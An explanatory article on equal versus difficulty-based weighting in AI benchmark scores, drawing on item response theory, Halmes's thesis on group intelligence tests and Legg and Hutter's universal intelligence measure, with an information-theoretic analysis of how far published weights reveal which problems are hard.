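# Equal or difficulty-based weights in benchmark scores, and whether published weights reveal which problems are hard

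## What is a composite benchmark score, and what do its weights do?

A benchmark is a set of problems that researchers give to AI systems in order to measure and compare what the systems can do. A problem may be a multiple-choice question, a piece of code to repair or one level of a game. Graders score each problem separately, usually with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Since a benchmark can hold thousands of problems, its designers normally boil the results down to one number, the composite score, and that number is usually a weighted average. If $x_j$ is the result on problem $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that problem, the score over $m$ problems is

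$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j x_j, \qquad \text{where} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j = 1.$$

A weight is the share of the composite score assigned to one problem. The weights add to 1, so scores range from 0 for a system that solves nothing to 1 for a system that solves everything, and a designer who raises one weight has to lower others. Designers often write weights as points, which can be converted to weights by dividing each problem's points by the total.

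Under equal weighting, also called uniform weighting, every problem has the weight $1/m$, so the score is the fraction of problems solved, or accuracy. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that this is the usual practice for AI benchmarks. It amounts to treating every problem as equally valuable. The alternative is informative weighting, where the weight depends on some property of the problem, such as its practical importance, the reliability of its grading, or its difficulty. The debate is mostly about difficulty, and whether a hard problem should count for more than an easy one.

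A small example shows what is at stake. A test has four easy problems and one hard one. System A solves the four easy problems and fails the hard one; system B solves two of the easy ones and the hard one. With equal weights each problem is worth 0.2, so A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6. Now let the hard problem count four times as much as an easy one. The points are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, which makes eight in total. A has earned four of them and scores 0.5, while B has earned six and scores 0.75. Neither system has changed a single answer, and the order has flipped. (The tipping point is a factor of two, where both systems score two thirds.)

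Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems only if each solves a problem that the other fails. If A solves every problem that B solves and one more, A scores higher under any choice of positive weights.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes a benchmark that uses informative weights. The benchmark consists of games with several levels each. A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human playing for the first time. Matching the human baseline scores 1, and taking twice as many actions scores 0.25. ARC Prize then averages the levels of a game using the level number as the weight, so the harder late levels count for much more than the easy opening ones. In a game of five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%,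 compared with 80% under equal weights. The final score is a plain average across games, so the benchmark uses informative weights within a game and equal weights between games.

In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) compared 72 ways of ranking 20 language models. Each model made 80 attempts at each question in four sets of 30 olympiad-style mathematics questions. Most methods gave rankings close to the one by plain accuracy. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was between 0.93 and 0.95 depending on the question set. The methods that differed most from plain accuracy were a few voting rules and the methods that weight questions by difficulty, and the lowest values in that group ranged from 0.68 to 0.79. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.68 means that about 30 of the 190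 possible pairs of models are in the opposite order. Difficulty weights therefore preserve most of a ranking, but they can decide a good number of the close comparisons.

### Difficulty and discrimination

"Difficult" has an exact meaning in item response theory, a branch of psychometrics (the science of mental testing) that models the chance that a given test taker gets a given problem right. Psychometricians call a problem an "item", hence the name. In its common three-parameter form the model is

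$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ describe the problem. The probability of a correct answer rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, from near $c$ for very weak test takers towards 1 for very strong ones.

The difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its floor and 1. When guessing plays no part ($c = 0$), half of the test takers with that ability succeed. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes harder items as those whose curves lie further to the right. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and the formula uses only the difference between them, so adding one unit to every test taker's ability and every problem's difficulty would not change any prediction.

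The discrimination, $a$, sets how steep the curve is around its midpoint. ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* explains it as how sharply an item differentiates between generally strong and generally weak test takers. On a problem with $b = 0$ and no guessing, two test takers with abilities of −1 and 1 succeed with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73 if $a = 1$. If $a = 3$, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, and one attempt by each will nearly always show who is stronger.

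The last parameter, $c$, is the success rate of somebody who knows nothing. For a question with four equally tempting options, it is about 0.25, which puts the midpoint of the curve at 0.625 instead of 0.5. Researchers who apply the theory to language models often leave $c$ out. For example, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) keep only difficulty and discrimination in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They warn that "ability" in such a model means performance on one benchmark, run in one particular way, not general intelligence.

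It is easy to run difficulty and discrimination together, but a very hard problem may discriminate badly. If every system fails it, it says nothing about which system is better, and the same goes for a problem that every system solves. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave 406 questions on Indian financial regulation to twelve language models and found that on 148 of them all twelve had the same result. Under equal weighting those 148 questions make up more than a third of the composite score, and they add exactly the same amount to every model's total. Giving extra weight to the ones that all twelve failed would lower all the scores and leave the ranking as it was. (The weights that statisticians derive from the two-parameter curve follow discrimination, not difficulty.)

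A raw count of correct answers ignores which problems a model solved. Weighting problems by how informative they are is attractive because it uses that information. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives an example of two models that have the same accuracy, 0.833, but solved different problems. Under its item response model, their estimated abilities are 1.2 and 0.6.

### Hard for whom?

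Researchers estimate a problem's difficulty, $b$, from the answers of some population of solvers, and a different population can produce a different value. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark. They then compared the estimates with signs of difficulty that people tend to rely on, such as school grade, length and the number of reasoning steps. The agreement was mostly weak and inconsistent. For example, the number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation with difficulty for the models of 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH, both sets of mathematics questions.

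Different tasks are easy for people and for models. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), a comparison of children with models that process both images and text, found that the humans were relatively better at addition and worse at fractions. The humans also found it easier to mentally rotate flat shapes than solid ones, while the models did better with solid shapes. A designer's judgment of difficulty can also be unreliable. Pall labelled each question easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps it required, but the labels predicted the pattern of success for only three of the twelve models.

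Even among language models, a problem that is hard for most may be easy for one. The item response curve can't represent this because it gives each test taker a single ability, so a model with a higher ability has a better predicted chance on every problem in the benchmark. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models of the same size, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose totals on a benchmark of 5,761 reasoning problems differ by only seven correct answers. Yet OpenBuddy does better on questions about adjective order, and Smaug does better on logic puzzles about the arrangement of three objects.

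"Difficulty" can mean two things. The first is difficulty for a stated population, which a designer can estimate before a new system arrives and build into the weights. The second is difficulty for one system, which is how likely that system is to fail the problem, or how many tokens or actions it needs to answer correctly. A system deciding where to put its effort needs the second kind. Weights based on the first are at best a rough guide to it, and how rough depends on how much the system resembles the population.

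### What a designer can disclose, and to whom

A designer who has chosen a scoring method can disclose three separate things, and can disclose one without the others.

The scoring rule is the whole procedure that turns answers into a score. A designer can state it in full without revealing anything about a particular problem, including its weight, as in "the score is a weighted average, and a problem counts for more the fewer systems solve it." Sometimes the designer can't give the weights in advance. The difficulty weights that Hariri and colleagues compared, for example, are post hoc weights, meaning that researchers compute them from the results after the test. Equal weighting is a special case, because anyone who knows the rule and the number of problems can work out every weight.

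Test takers most often see the weights as points printed beside each problem, as on many school exams. Whether these points reveal anything about difficulty depends on how the designer chose them. Points based on a subject's importance may have little to do with difficulty, and equal points reveal nothing about which problems are harder.

Designers can also publish how hard the problems are, with or without matching weights. Pall's released questions are labeled easy, medium or hard, although the accuracy score counts them all equally. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize publishes the rule, the weight of each level and the fact that later levels are harder, so a player who knows the current level's number also knows its weight and its place in the order of difficulty.

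A developer who learns the weights before the test can use them to decide what to train for, even if the system has no access to them during the test. Haupt and colleagues model this situation: a designer publishes a weighted score, and a laboratory responds by dividing its effort among different kinds of training. The laboratory puts more effort into an activity when it yields more weighted score or takes fewer resources. Haupt and colleagues therefore treat the choice of weights as a way to steer what laboratories improve.

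A system that is told the weights during a test can use them to decide which problems to attempt and how long to spend on each. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) shows models a point value for every problem for this purpose, though it sets every value to one. Telling developers the weights can also inform later systems, since scoring rules posted on a public website may well end up in those systems' training data. But the reasons for telling developers and systems are different, and so are the risks.

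Telling a system the weights can reveal which problems are hard, but a system with limited effort needs the weights to plan. In the earlier test with four easy problems and one hard one, suppose a single limit on tokens, actions or time covers all five. The hard problem uses as much of that limit as two easy ones, and the limit allows four easy ones. A and B could now be the same system following two different plans: do all the easy problems, or do the hard one and two easy ones. The first plan scores higher with equal weights, and the second scores higher if the hard problem counts four times as much as an easy one. A system that isn't given the weights can only guess which plan is better, which seems unfair to it and makes the test noisy. But if the designer prints "4 points" beside one problem and "1 point" beside the others, the system can identify the hard problem without reading any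 of them, and judging difficulty may be one of the abilities the test is supposed to measure. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a master's thesis on testing groups of agents, saw this conflict as a reason to weight all problems equally. This leaves open whether a designer can tell a system what counts without also revealing what is hard.

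## How does the argument for equal weights run?

Halmes wrote the thesis at the Universitat Politècnica de València under José Hernández-Orallo, who had been designing formal intelligence tests for machines since the 1990s. The aim was to find out what such a test might look like for a group of cooperating programs. An agent working on one problem is unavailable for the others, so the group has to divide its members among the problems, and Halmes wanted the test to measure how well it does so. To divide them sensibly, the group needs some idea of which problems are hard, and the tester has to decide whether to provide that information.

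### The simulated test

The agents in the thesis never solve anything. Halmes left out the content of the problems and simulated only whether each answer is right. Every problem has two possible answers, and an agent with ability $\alpha$ gives the right answer to a problem of difficulty $\lambda$ with probability

$$P_\lambda(\alpha) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\lambda/\alpha}}.$$

The agent is always right at difficulty zero, and its probability of being right falls towards one half, the same as a coin flip, as difficulty grows. This probability depends only on the ratio of difficulty to ability, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The item response curve uses their difference instead.

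Agents that work on the same problem vote, and the majority answer becomes the group's answer, with a coin flip to settle ties. If the agents answer independently and are right more often than wrong, a larger group is more accurate, with diminishing returns. But Halmes proves that four equally able agents do no better than three, and six no better than five, because an even number can tie. A problem that nobody works on scores zero.

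No agent is in charge of the others. They divide themselves up by a threshold rule that biologists devised to describe ants of the genus *Pheidole*. In those colonies small workers do the everyday tasks and large workers do exceptional ones such as defence, but the large ones take over the everyday work if somebody removes the small ones. In the simulation, each problem $j$ has a stimulus $S_j$, a number that stands for how urgently it needs workers, and each agent $i$ has a threshold $\theta_{ij}$ for each problem. The agent takes up the problem with probability

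$$\frac{S_j^2}{S_j^2 + \theta_{ij}^2},$$

which is 50% when the stimulus equals the threshold and 80% when it is twice as high. In every round an agent leaves its current problem with probability 0.5 and chooses again, possibly the same one.

The stimulus of a problem gets a fixed boost each round. It loses some of that boost when many agents are working on the problem, and more when the group has been answering it well. An agent's threshold falls for the problem it is working on and rises for the others, so agents tend to stay with one problem. Halmes tried this basic form of the rule with two agents, each a specialist in one of two problems, and they spent only 50% of the time on their own speciality, no better than chance. The figure rose to 70% once the thresholds also took account of each agent's past success on each problem.

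### Twelve agents and three problems

Halmes's main experiment used 12 agents of ability 5 and three problems with difficulties 3, 5 and 6. A single agent solves these problems 73.1%, 61.9% and 58.3% of the time, respectively. The results are averages over 30 runs of 1,000 rounds each.

Halmes first made the difficulties public by changing the threshold rule by hand, so that the hardest problem's stimulus rose faster and reacted less to crowding, while the easiest problem's rose more slowly and reacted more. Agents moved from the easiest problem to the hardest. The group's accuracy fell considerably on the easiest problem and rose slowly on the hardest. At one setting its accuracy was nearly equal on all three problems, and at stronger settings it did better on the hard problems than on the easy one. Halmes concluded that information about difficulty can help a group use its members well,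 especially if the test values some problems more than others.

Halmes set the group the goal of nearly equal accuracy on all three problems, this time without telling it how difficult each one was. The first three attempts estimated each problem's difficulty from the group's recent accuracy on it, with mediocre results. Once the accuracies are level, they no longer show which problem is hard, and the agents drift back towards an even split. A fourth attempt used each agent's individual success rate on each problem, averaged over the members. This rate doesn't depend on how many agents are voting on the same problem, so it still shows which one is hard when the group's accuracies are level. With it the group reached nearly even accuracy, without the overall loss of accuracy in the first three attempts.

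This is decent evidence that, under favourable conditions, a group can work out which problems are hard without being told. The agents faced the same three problems for 1,000 rounds and could track how often they were right. A language model that is given each question once and gets no results until the end can't do this, so it would have to judge difficulty from the content of the question.

Equal accuracy across problems is also a strange goal for a group facing an equally weighted test. By the formula above, four agents on each problem give accuracies of about 82%, 68% and 62%, an average of 70.7%. The best fixed split under equal weights puts five agents on the easiest problem and three on each of the others, leaving one unused, for an average of 72.5%. This is because extra voters raise accuracy more on problems where each voter is right more often. To even out the accuracies, the group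 has to move agents to the harder problems instead. With one agent on the easiest problem, five on the middle one and six on the hardest, it gets 73%, 72% and 65%, and the average drops to 70.0%. So the experiment shows a group discovering difficulty and acting on it, but in a way that would slightly lower its score under the equal weights Halmes goes on to recommend.

A problem's nominal difficulty may not match how hard it is for a particular group. Halmes kept the same three problems and 12 agents but made nine agents specialists in the hardest problem and three specialists in the middle one. A specialist has three times the usual ability. Under the ordinary threshold rule, the group scored 83.9% on the problem of difficulty 3, 85.25% on difficulty 5 and 87.0% on difficulty 6, so it did best on the nominally hardest problem. This is because, under the formula, a specialist is right 81%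 of the time on the hardest problem, whereas nobody working alone is right more than 73% of the time on the easiest. Announcing the difficulties as 3, 5 and 6 would have misled this group about where it needed help.

### The deduction and its weak points

From here Halmes argues for equal weights in what amounts to four steps.

1. The tester should not tell the group how difficult the problems are.
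2. The tester must tell the group the weights, because a group can't aim for the highest score without knowing how its results will be combined.
3. If the weights rise with difficulty, they are an increasing function of it, and an increasing function of a measure of difficulty is itself a measure of difficulty. Disclosing the weights would therefore disclose what step 1 says to withhold.
4. So the weights must be equal.

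Weights that fall with difficulty would be no better, since the group would only have to read the list backwards.

Halmes gives two reasons for the first step. The first is that no single measure of difficulty is right for every group, as the specialists show. The second, which Halmes considers more important, is that a capable group can work out the difficulties for itself, so a test that doesn't reveal them will better separate good groups from bad ones. These reasons are in tension, because publishing the tester's numbers gives away something useful only if they fit the group, and in that case the first reason no longer applies. The second reason also depends on a choice about what the test should measure. A designer who only wants to know whether the problems get solved has no reason to hide which ones are hard. The thesis has no experiment on whether hiding the difficulties helps separate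 good groups from bad ones. In the runs with hidden difficulty, all 12 agents had the same ability, and Halmes did not compare a strong group with a weak one.

The simulations don't test the second step, though it sounds obvious. No group in them received a set of weights or tried to maximise a composite score. The agents followed the threshold rule, and Halmes adjusted its parameters until the accuracies came out as desired. The thesis doesn't examine whether a tested system needs each problem's weight or could manage with less information.

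Step 3 is mathematically correct. If weights strictly increase with difficulty, sorting the problems by weight sorts them by difficulty. But this works only if the weights depend on difficulty alone, and it gives the order of difficulty as the designer judges it. For the specialists, weights that rose from the first problem to the third would have correctly shown what each problem was worth, but the implied order of difficulty would have been exactly wrong for that group.

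The last step is slightly overstated. Halmes calls equal weighting "the only (non random) weighting scheme which provides no information" about difficulty, but weights based on some unrelated property would hide it too. The conclusion still follows for a designer who accepts the first two steps and has to choose between equal weights and weights that rise with difficulty.

Halmes never tested the argument for equal weights. No experiment in the thesis compares groups that know they face equal weights with groups that know they face unequal ones. The thesis does not contain a weighting function. When introducing the specialists, Halmes notes that without one it makes no sense to speak of an optimal way to divide the agents, and then reports the accuracy on each problem separately. The experiments support the claim that a group can learn difficulty from experience. The case for equal weights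 builds on these results, but it depends on its first two steps, and a designer can reasonably reject both.

### Changing problems

Halmes also gives reasons that don't depend on the deduction. The most original concerns tests whose problems change while a group is taking them. Two groups may do equally well on a fixed set of problems, even though only one of them would notice a change and reassign its members accordingly. A test that includes such changes can distinguish the two groups. But if the weights follow difficulty, the tester has to revise and announce them after every change, and both groups learn from the announcement that something has happened.

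Suppose the weights are proportional to the difficulties 3, 5 and 6, which makes them 0.21, 0.36 and 0.43. Halfway through the test, the easiest and hardest problems swap difficulties. An agent working on the formerly easiest problem now succeeds 58% of the time instead of 73%, and it would need several dozen answers to be reasonably sure that the drop isn't bad luck. If the tester announces that the weights are now 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21, the agent knows about the swap immediately. Equal weights would stay at one third and not reveal it. If the tester kept the old difficulty-based weights, the problem that is now hardest would count least, which defeats the purpose of weighting by difficulty.

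This argument is good where it applies, but it doesn't apply to a fixed set of questions, because nothing in the set changes. Halmes's experiment on changing environments doesn't quite match the argument either. Two specialists worked on two problems for 2,500 rounds. Halfway through, after the agents had settled, Halmes exchanged their specialities. They then tried the other problem more and more often and eventually switched permanently. So agents using the threshold rule can adapt to an unannounced change, but the experiment changed the agents' skills rather than the difficulty of the problems, and it didn't include a comparison group that had been warned.

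### Doing well across the range

According to Halmes, a capable group should do well on both hard and easy problems, while a weaker group does well only on the easy ones. Equal weights reflect this expectation and still separate the two groups. That is true, but any other positive weights would separate them too.

The choice of weights matters when the stronger system fails something easy. Halmes gives the example of a drawing of a bus, with the question of which way it is going. Halmes reports that most pre-school children correctly answer left, because the door isn't visible and must be on the far side (in a country that drives on the right), while most adults can't answer. If a test has one problem of this kind and one hard problem, and the more able system solves only the hard one while the less able system solves only the easy one, equal weights give a tie. Halmes concedes that the hard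 problem ought to matter more in such a case, but proposes including more problems like it instead of raising its weight.

### No universal measure of difficulty

Halmes gives a simpler reason for equal weights. If there is no universal measure of difficulty, there is no correct function of it to use as a weight, and equal weights avoid the problem. In a footnote, Halmes names one candidate for such a measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

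Hernández-Orallo (2026) has since built a test on a related idea in *Artificiality's First Exam*. A tested model sees the beginning of a sequence and has to give the next five terms. To measure a sequence's difficulty, Hernández-Orallo looks for the hint in ordinary language that takes the fewest bits and leads a small reference model to the right continuation. A hint takes more bits when its words are less probable to the reference model, given the sequence so far. The difficulty is this number of bits plus the logarithm of the number of tokens that the reference model processes. It doesn't depend on how many people or models have solved the problem, so it can grade problems that no current model solves. On 51 sequences and 12 language models, the rank correlation between this difficulty and success was −0.79.

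The difficulty scale still depends on the reference model, however. When Hernández-Orallo replaced Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with the smaller Qwen3-8B, many of the same sequences came out harder. The number that passed all the checks also fell from 51 to 32, because the smaller model could not continue many of the complex sequences with any hint it received. Halmes's claim therefore needs narrowing, since a designer can now calculate difficulty in advance for one class of problems, though only relative to a chosen model. A designer can base weights on difficulty for a stated population instead of a universal measure, but cannot then claim that they are the only right weights.

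### Legg and Hutter's weights

There was a prominent formal measure of machine intelligence at the time that used very unequal weights, and Halmes treats it as an objection. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, which is anything the agent can interact with and receive rewards from, such as a game. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so a 20-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. If this is the right way to measure an individual's intelligence, it is hard to see why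 a test for groups should weight everything equally.

Legg and Hutter give two reasons for these weights. First, there are infinitely many environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite, and some must count for more than others. Second, they decide which ones count for more by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests for people also rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. Giving simple environments more weight raises the scores of agents that expect the simple continuation.

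They say explicitly that the weights follow complexity, not difficulty. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The weights represent what the agent should expect before it has seen anything, since it doesn't know which environment it is in. This makes them different from the points on an exam. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, uses the same $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as its prior probabilities. The ideal agent therefore has the weights built in, whereas Halmes wants to withhold any informative weights from the group.

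Halmes replies that the measure gives the easiest problems the highest weight, and that a very able agent may do worse than a less able one on exactly those. (Strictly they are the simplest problems, though complexity does put a rough ceiling on how hard an environment can be.) Halmes also offers a compromise, which is to weight the problems equally within a test of $m$ problems and apply the complexity weights to whole tests:

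$$\tilde\Upsilon(n) = \sum_{\mathcal{M} \in \mathcal{E}} 2^{-K(\mathcal{M})} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{1}{m}\, \bar\Phi(j, n).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is one set of problems, $\mathcal{E}$ is the collection of all such sets, and $\bar\Phi(j, n)$ is the average accuracy of a group of $n$ agents on problem $j$. This measure keeps equal weights inside each test, but the simplest tests still dominate the total, so the original complaint now applies to whole tests. Halmes isn't convinced either, and would rather measure a group by the average complexity of the tests on which it clearly beats chance.

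Halmes doesn't give the simpler answer that a benchmark has a finite number of problems, so the impossibility of equal weights over an infinite set doesn't affect it. The remaining argument against equal weights is Occam's razor, which critics dispute. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging an agent by its decisions in many environments but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely. They also find the word "simplicity" too vague to support the argument.

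The weights are also lopsided. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at 100 or below. Complexity depends on the reference machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes complexities by no more than a fixed number of bits, so Halmes believed that another machine would give the same result. But complexity is in the exponent of the weight, so a difference of ten bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a thousand. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter criticized Hutter's own definition on this point, proving that the resulting measure is "entirely subjective".

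Even so, researchers still use the theory. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. But the theory has always been far removed from the practice of scoring benchmarks. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which develops a practical version, describes the original measure as a theoretical definition that can't evaluate real agents directly.

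The year after supervising the thesis, Hernández-Orallo (2014) returned to the subject in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* and did not fully side with Halmes. The paper revisits a test from 1998 in which people or programs continue sequences of letters. The test's score adds up the success rates at the difficulty levels $h = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, each multiplied by $h^e$. With $e = 0$ all levels count the same, and with $e = 1$ level 8 counts eight times as much as level 1. Hernández-Orallo objects to $2^{-K}$ because it favours easy problems, whereas intuitively hard problems should count more or, at most, all difficulties should count the same.

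The note also shows how to do without shrinking weights when the set of problems is infinite. Hernández-Orallo defines the difficulty of a task as the length of the shortest program that performs it acceptably. An agent that is itself a program of 80 bits then fails every task of difficulty above 80, since if it succeeded, the task would have a solution of 80 bits and its difficulty could not be higher than that. Every agent's success rate therefore drops to zero at some level, and the plain sum over all levels is finite. (One level can still contain infinitely many tasks, and among those Hernández-Orallo keeps the weights $2^{-K}$.)

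Weighting every difficulty level equally gives every problem equal weight only if each level has the same number of problems. For example, if a test has ten easy problems and two hard ones, and the two levels count equally, each hard problem is worth 0.25 and each easy one 0.05, so the weights still reveal which problems are hard.

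## How much do published weights reveal about difficulty?

Published weights can reveal anything from nothing to the complete order of difficulty. Suppose a test has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one. Before a system reads the test, these counts leave $6!/(3!\,2!\,1!) = 60$ ways to assign the levels to the six problems. If the designer prints 1 point beside each easy problem, 2 beside each medium one and 3 beside the hard one, only one of the 60 remains.

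We can measure this information in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so narrowing $N$ possibilities down to one takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 5.9 bits when $N = 60$. If all six problems differ in difficulty and the weights rise strictly with difficulty, the weights identify one of $6! = 720$ possible orders, which takes about 9.5 bits. Every row of the table starts from these 720 orders.

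| Points on the six problems | Orders still possible | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 720 | 0 |
| 4 for the hardest, 1 for each of the others | 120 | 2.6 |
| 1, 2 or 3, in three tiers | 12 | 5.9 |
| Six different values | 1 | 9.5 |

The size of the gaps between the points doesn't affect these counts, so points of 1, 2 and 3 reveal the same tiers as points of 1, 10 and 100. But if the designer also publishes the formula, a system can use it to work out more from the weights than the order of difficulty. For example, when weights are proportional to difficulty, a problem with twice the weight is twice as difficult. The system still can't tell whether the test as a whole is hard, because the weights add to 1 and doubling every difficulty would leave them unchanged.

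Weights that fall with difficulty reveal as much as weights that rise with it. Legg and Hutter's weights fall with complexity, and anyone who saw one could recover the complexity exactly, as $-\log_2$ of the weight. Hiding whether the weights rise or fall conceals little. If six problems all have different weights, the system can narrow their difficulty order to two possibilities, the true order and its reverse, so it lacks only one of the 9.5 bits needed to specify the order. It can often get that bit by reading one obviously easy problem.

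### Noisy weights

These counts assume that the weights match the difficulties perfectly. Suppose instead that a test has two tiers, easy and hard, which are equally common, and that the designer's label is wrong with probability $e$ in either tier. The information per problem is then

$$I = 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

$I$ is the mutual information between label and difficulty, which is the average number of bits that one provides about the other. $H(e)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the system has seen the label. A label that is never wrong carries 1 bit. If it is wrong 20% of the time, it carries about 0.28 bits, so the labels of 100 problems provide 28 bits instead of 100. Even a 10% error rate costs nearly half of the information. At 50% the label is worthless, and beyond that the information rises again, up to a full bit for a label that is always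 wrong. (That is the case of decreasing weights.)

Real labels can be much noisier than this. Of the three models whose results fitted Pall's labels of easy, medium and hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the clearest decline, from 83.1% correct on the easy questions to 68.8% on the hard ones. In an even mix of easy and hard questions, the label would still give only about 0.02 bits of information about whether the model will answer correctly, because the model gets most of both kinds right.

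Designers may also mix difficulty with other considerations. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, each problem's author sets the points for its subquestions, and these points "reflect importance or difficulty". Suppose half of the points on a two-tier test follow difficulty perfectly, the other half follow importance, which is unrelated to difficulty, and a system can't tell which half is which. A high value then correctly indicates a hard problem 75% of the time, and the leak is 0.19 bits per problem, much less than if all the points followed difficulty.

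### When do weights leak nothing?

Let $D$ stand for the difficulties of the problems, $W$ for their weights and $X$ for their texts. The weights leak nothing if

$$P(D \mid X, W) = P(D \mid X),$$

which means that the weights are independent of difficulty given the problem text. Somebody who has read the problems would have the same beliefs about their difficulty with or without the weights.

Equal weights and random weights reveal nothing about which problems are hard. Weights based on some other property may also reveal nothing beyond what a system can tell from the question itself. For example, a medical test could give cardiology questions double weight because heart disease is common. If cardiology questions are no harder than the rest, the double weight doesn't reveal difficulty. Even if they are harder, it may add no information, because a system can already tell that a question is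 about the heart. The same applies to weights set by practical value. But if the designer also gives the harder cardiology questions slightly more weight than the easier ones, the published weights reveal which cardiology questions are hard.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta set every problem's value to one because a value that correlates with difficulty would let a model infer difficulty from the prompt, and language models are known to exploit such surface cues. Correlation is a good warning sign but an incomplete test, because points can reveal difficulty even when the correlation is zero. Suppose a third of the problems are easy, a third medium and a third hard, and the designer gives them 2, 1 and 2 points respectively. The correlation between points and difficulty level is zero, yet the points reveal exactly which problems are medium, which amounts to 0.92 bits of information about difficulty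 per problem.

Weights can be independent of difficulty across the whole test and still reveal which problems are hard once the system has read the text. Suppose half of the problems are hard and, independently, half are important, and the weights depend only on importance. Suppose also that a problem has a long statement whenever it is hard or important, and a short one otherwise. Two thirds of the problems with long statements are then hard. If one of them has a low weight, it isn't important, so it must be hard. This case is contrived, but it shows why the condition has to mention the text.

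How much published weights reveal also depends on how the designer would have weighted other problems. Equal points reveal nothing about difficulty if the designer would have assigned them regardless of difficulty. If the designer is known to give harder problems more points, equal points reveal that the problems are equally hard.

Taken literally, the condition is too easy to meet. The text of a problem largely determines how hard it is for a stated population of solvers, so a reader with unlimited time and knowledge could work out the difficulty and would learn nothing new from any weight. For a real system, $X$ should stand for what the system can work out from the text before it has to commit its effort. Even weights that a designer calculates from the text alone can then leak information about difficulty. For example, Hernández-Orallo's difficulty measure for sequences depends only on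 the sequence and a reference model, but finding it takes a search for the shortest useful hint. A system that was given the result without doing the search would learn something it probably couldn't tell from a quick read.

### How much can the system already tell?

A system that already judges difficulty well learns little from the weights. In the two-tier example, the label with a 20% error rate provides 0.28 bits to a system with no other information about difficulty. If the system's own judgment is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the label's, the label adds only 0.10 bits. It never changes the system's best guess, because the system is still right 69% of the time when the two disagree. The label changes only the system's confidence, though this may still affect which problems it tries first.

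Evidence on how well language models judge difficulty is mixed. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions, given the correct answers. The exams covered medicine, English reading, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty measured from real students, ranging from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. Bigger and newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5, for example, averaged 0.34, below GPT-4.1's 0.44.

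Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, recorded models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally, after the models had read a problem and before they answered. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the problem's difficulty. For problems from an American mathematics competition, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty estimates based on human results. For programming contest problems, the best correlation was 0.81.

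These findings can be roughly compared by converting the correlations to bits. If two quantities jointly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits, so 0.28 comes to 0.06 bits per problem and 0.88 comes to 1.1 bits. The comparison is imperfect because the problem sets differ. The probes also had advantages that a model taking a test lacks, since Lugoloobi and Russell trained them on problems of known difficulty and reported the best result among many layers and positions in the text. Still, models probably compute a good deal about human difficulty that doesn't show up in their ratings. If so, difficulty weights would add little for a model that can act on this information, but much more for other models.

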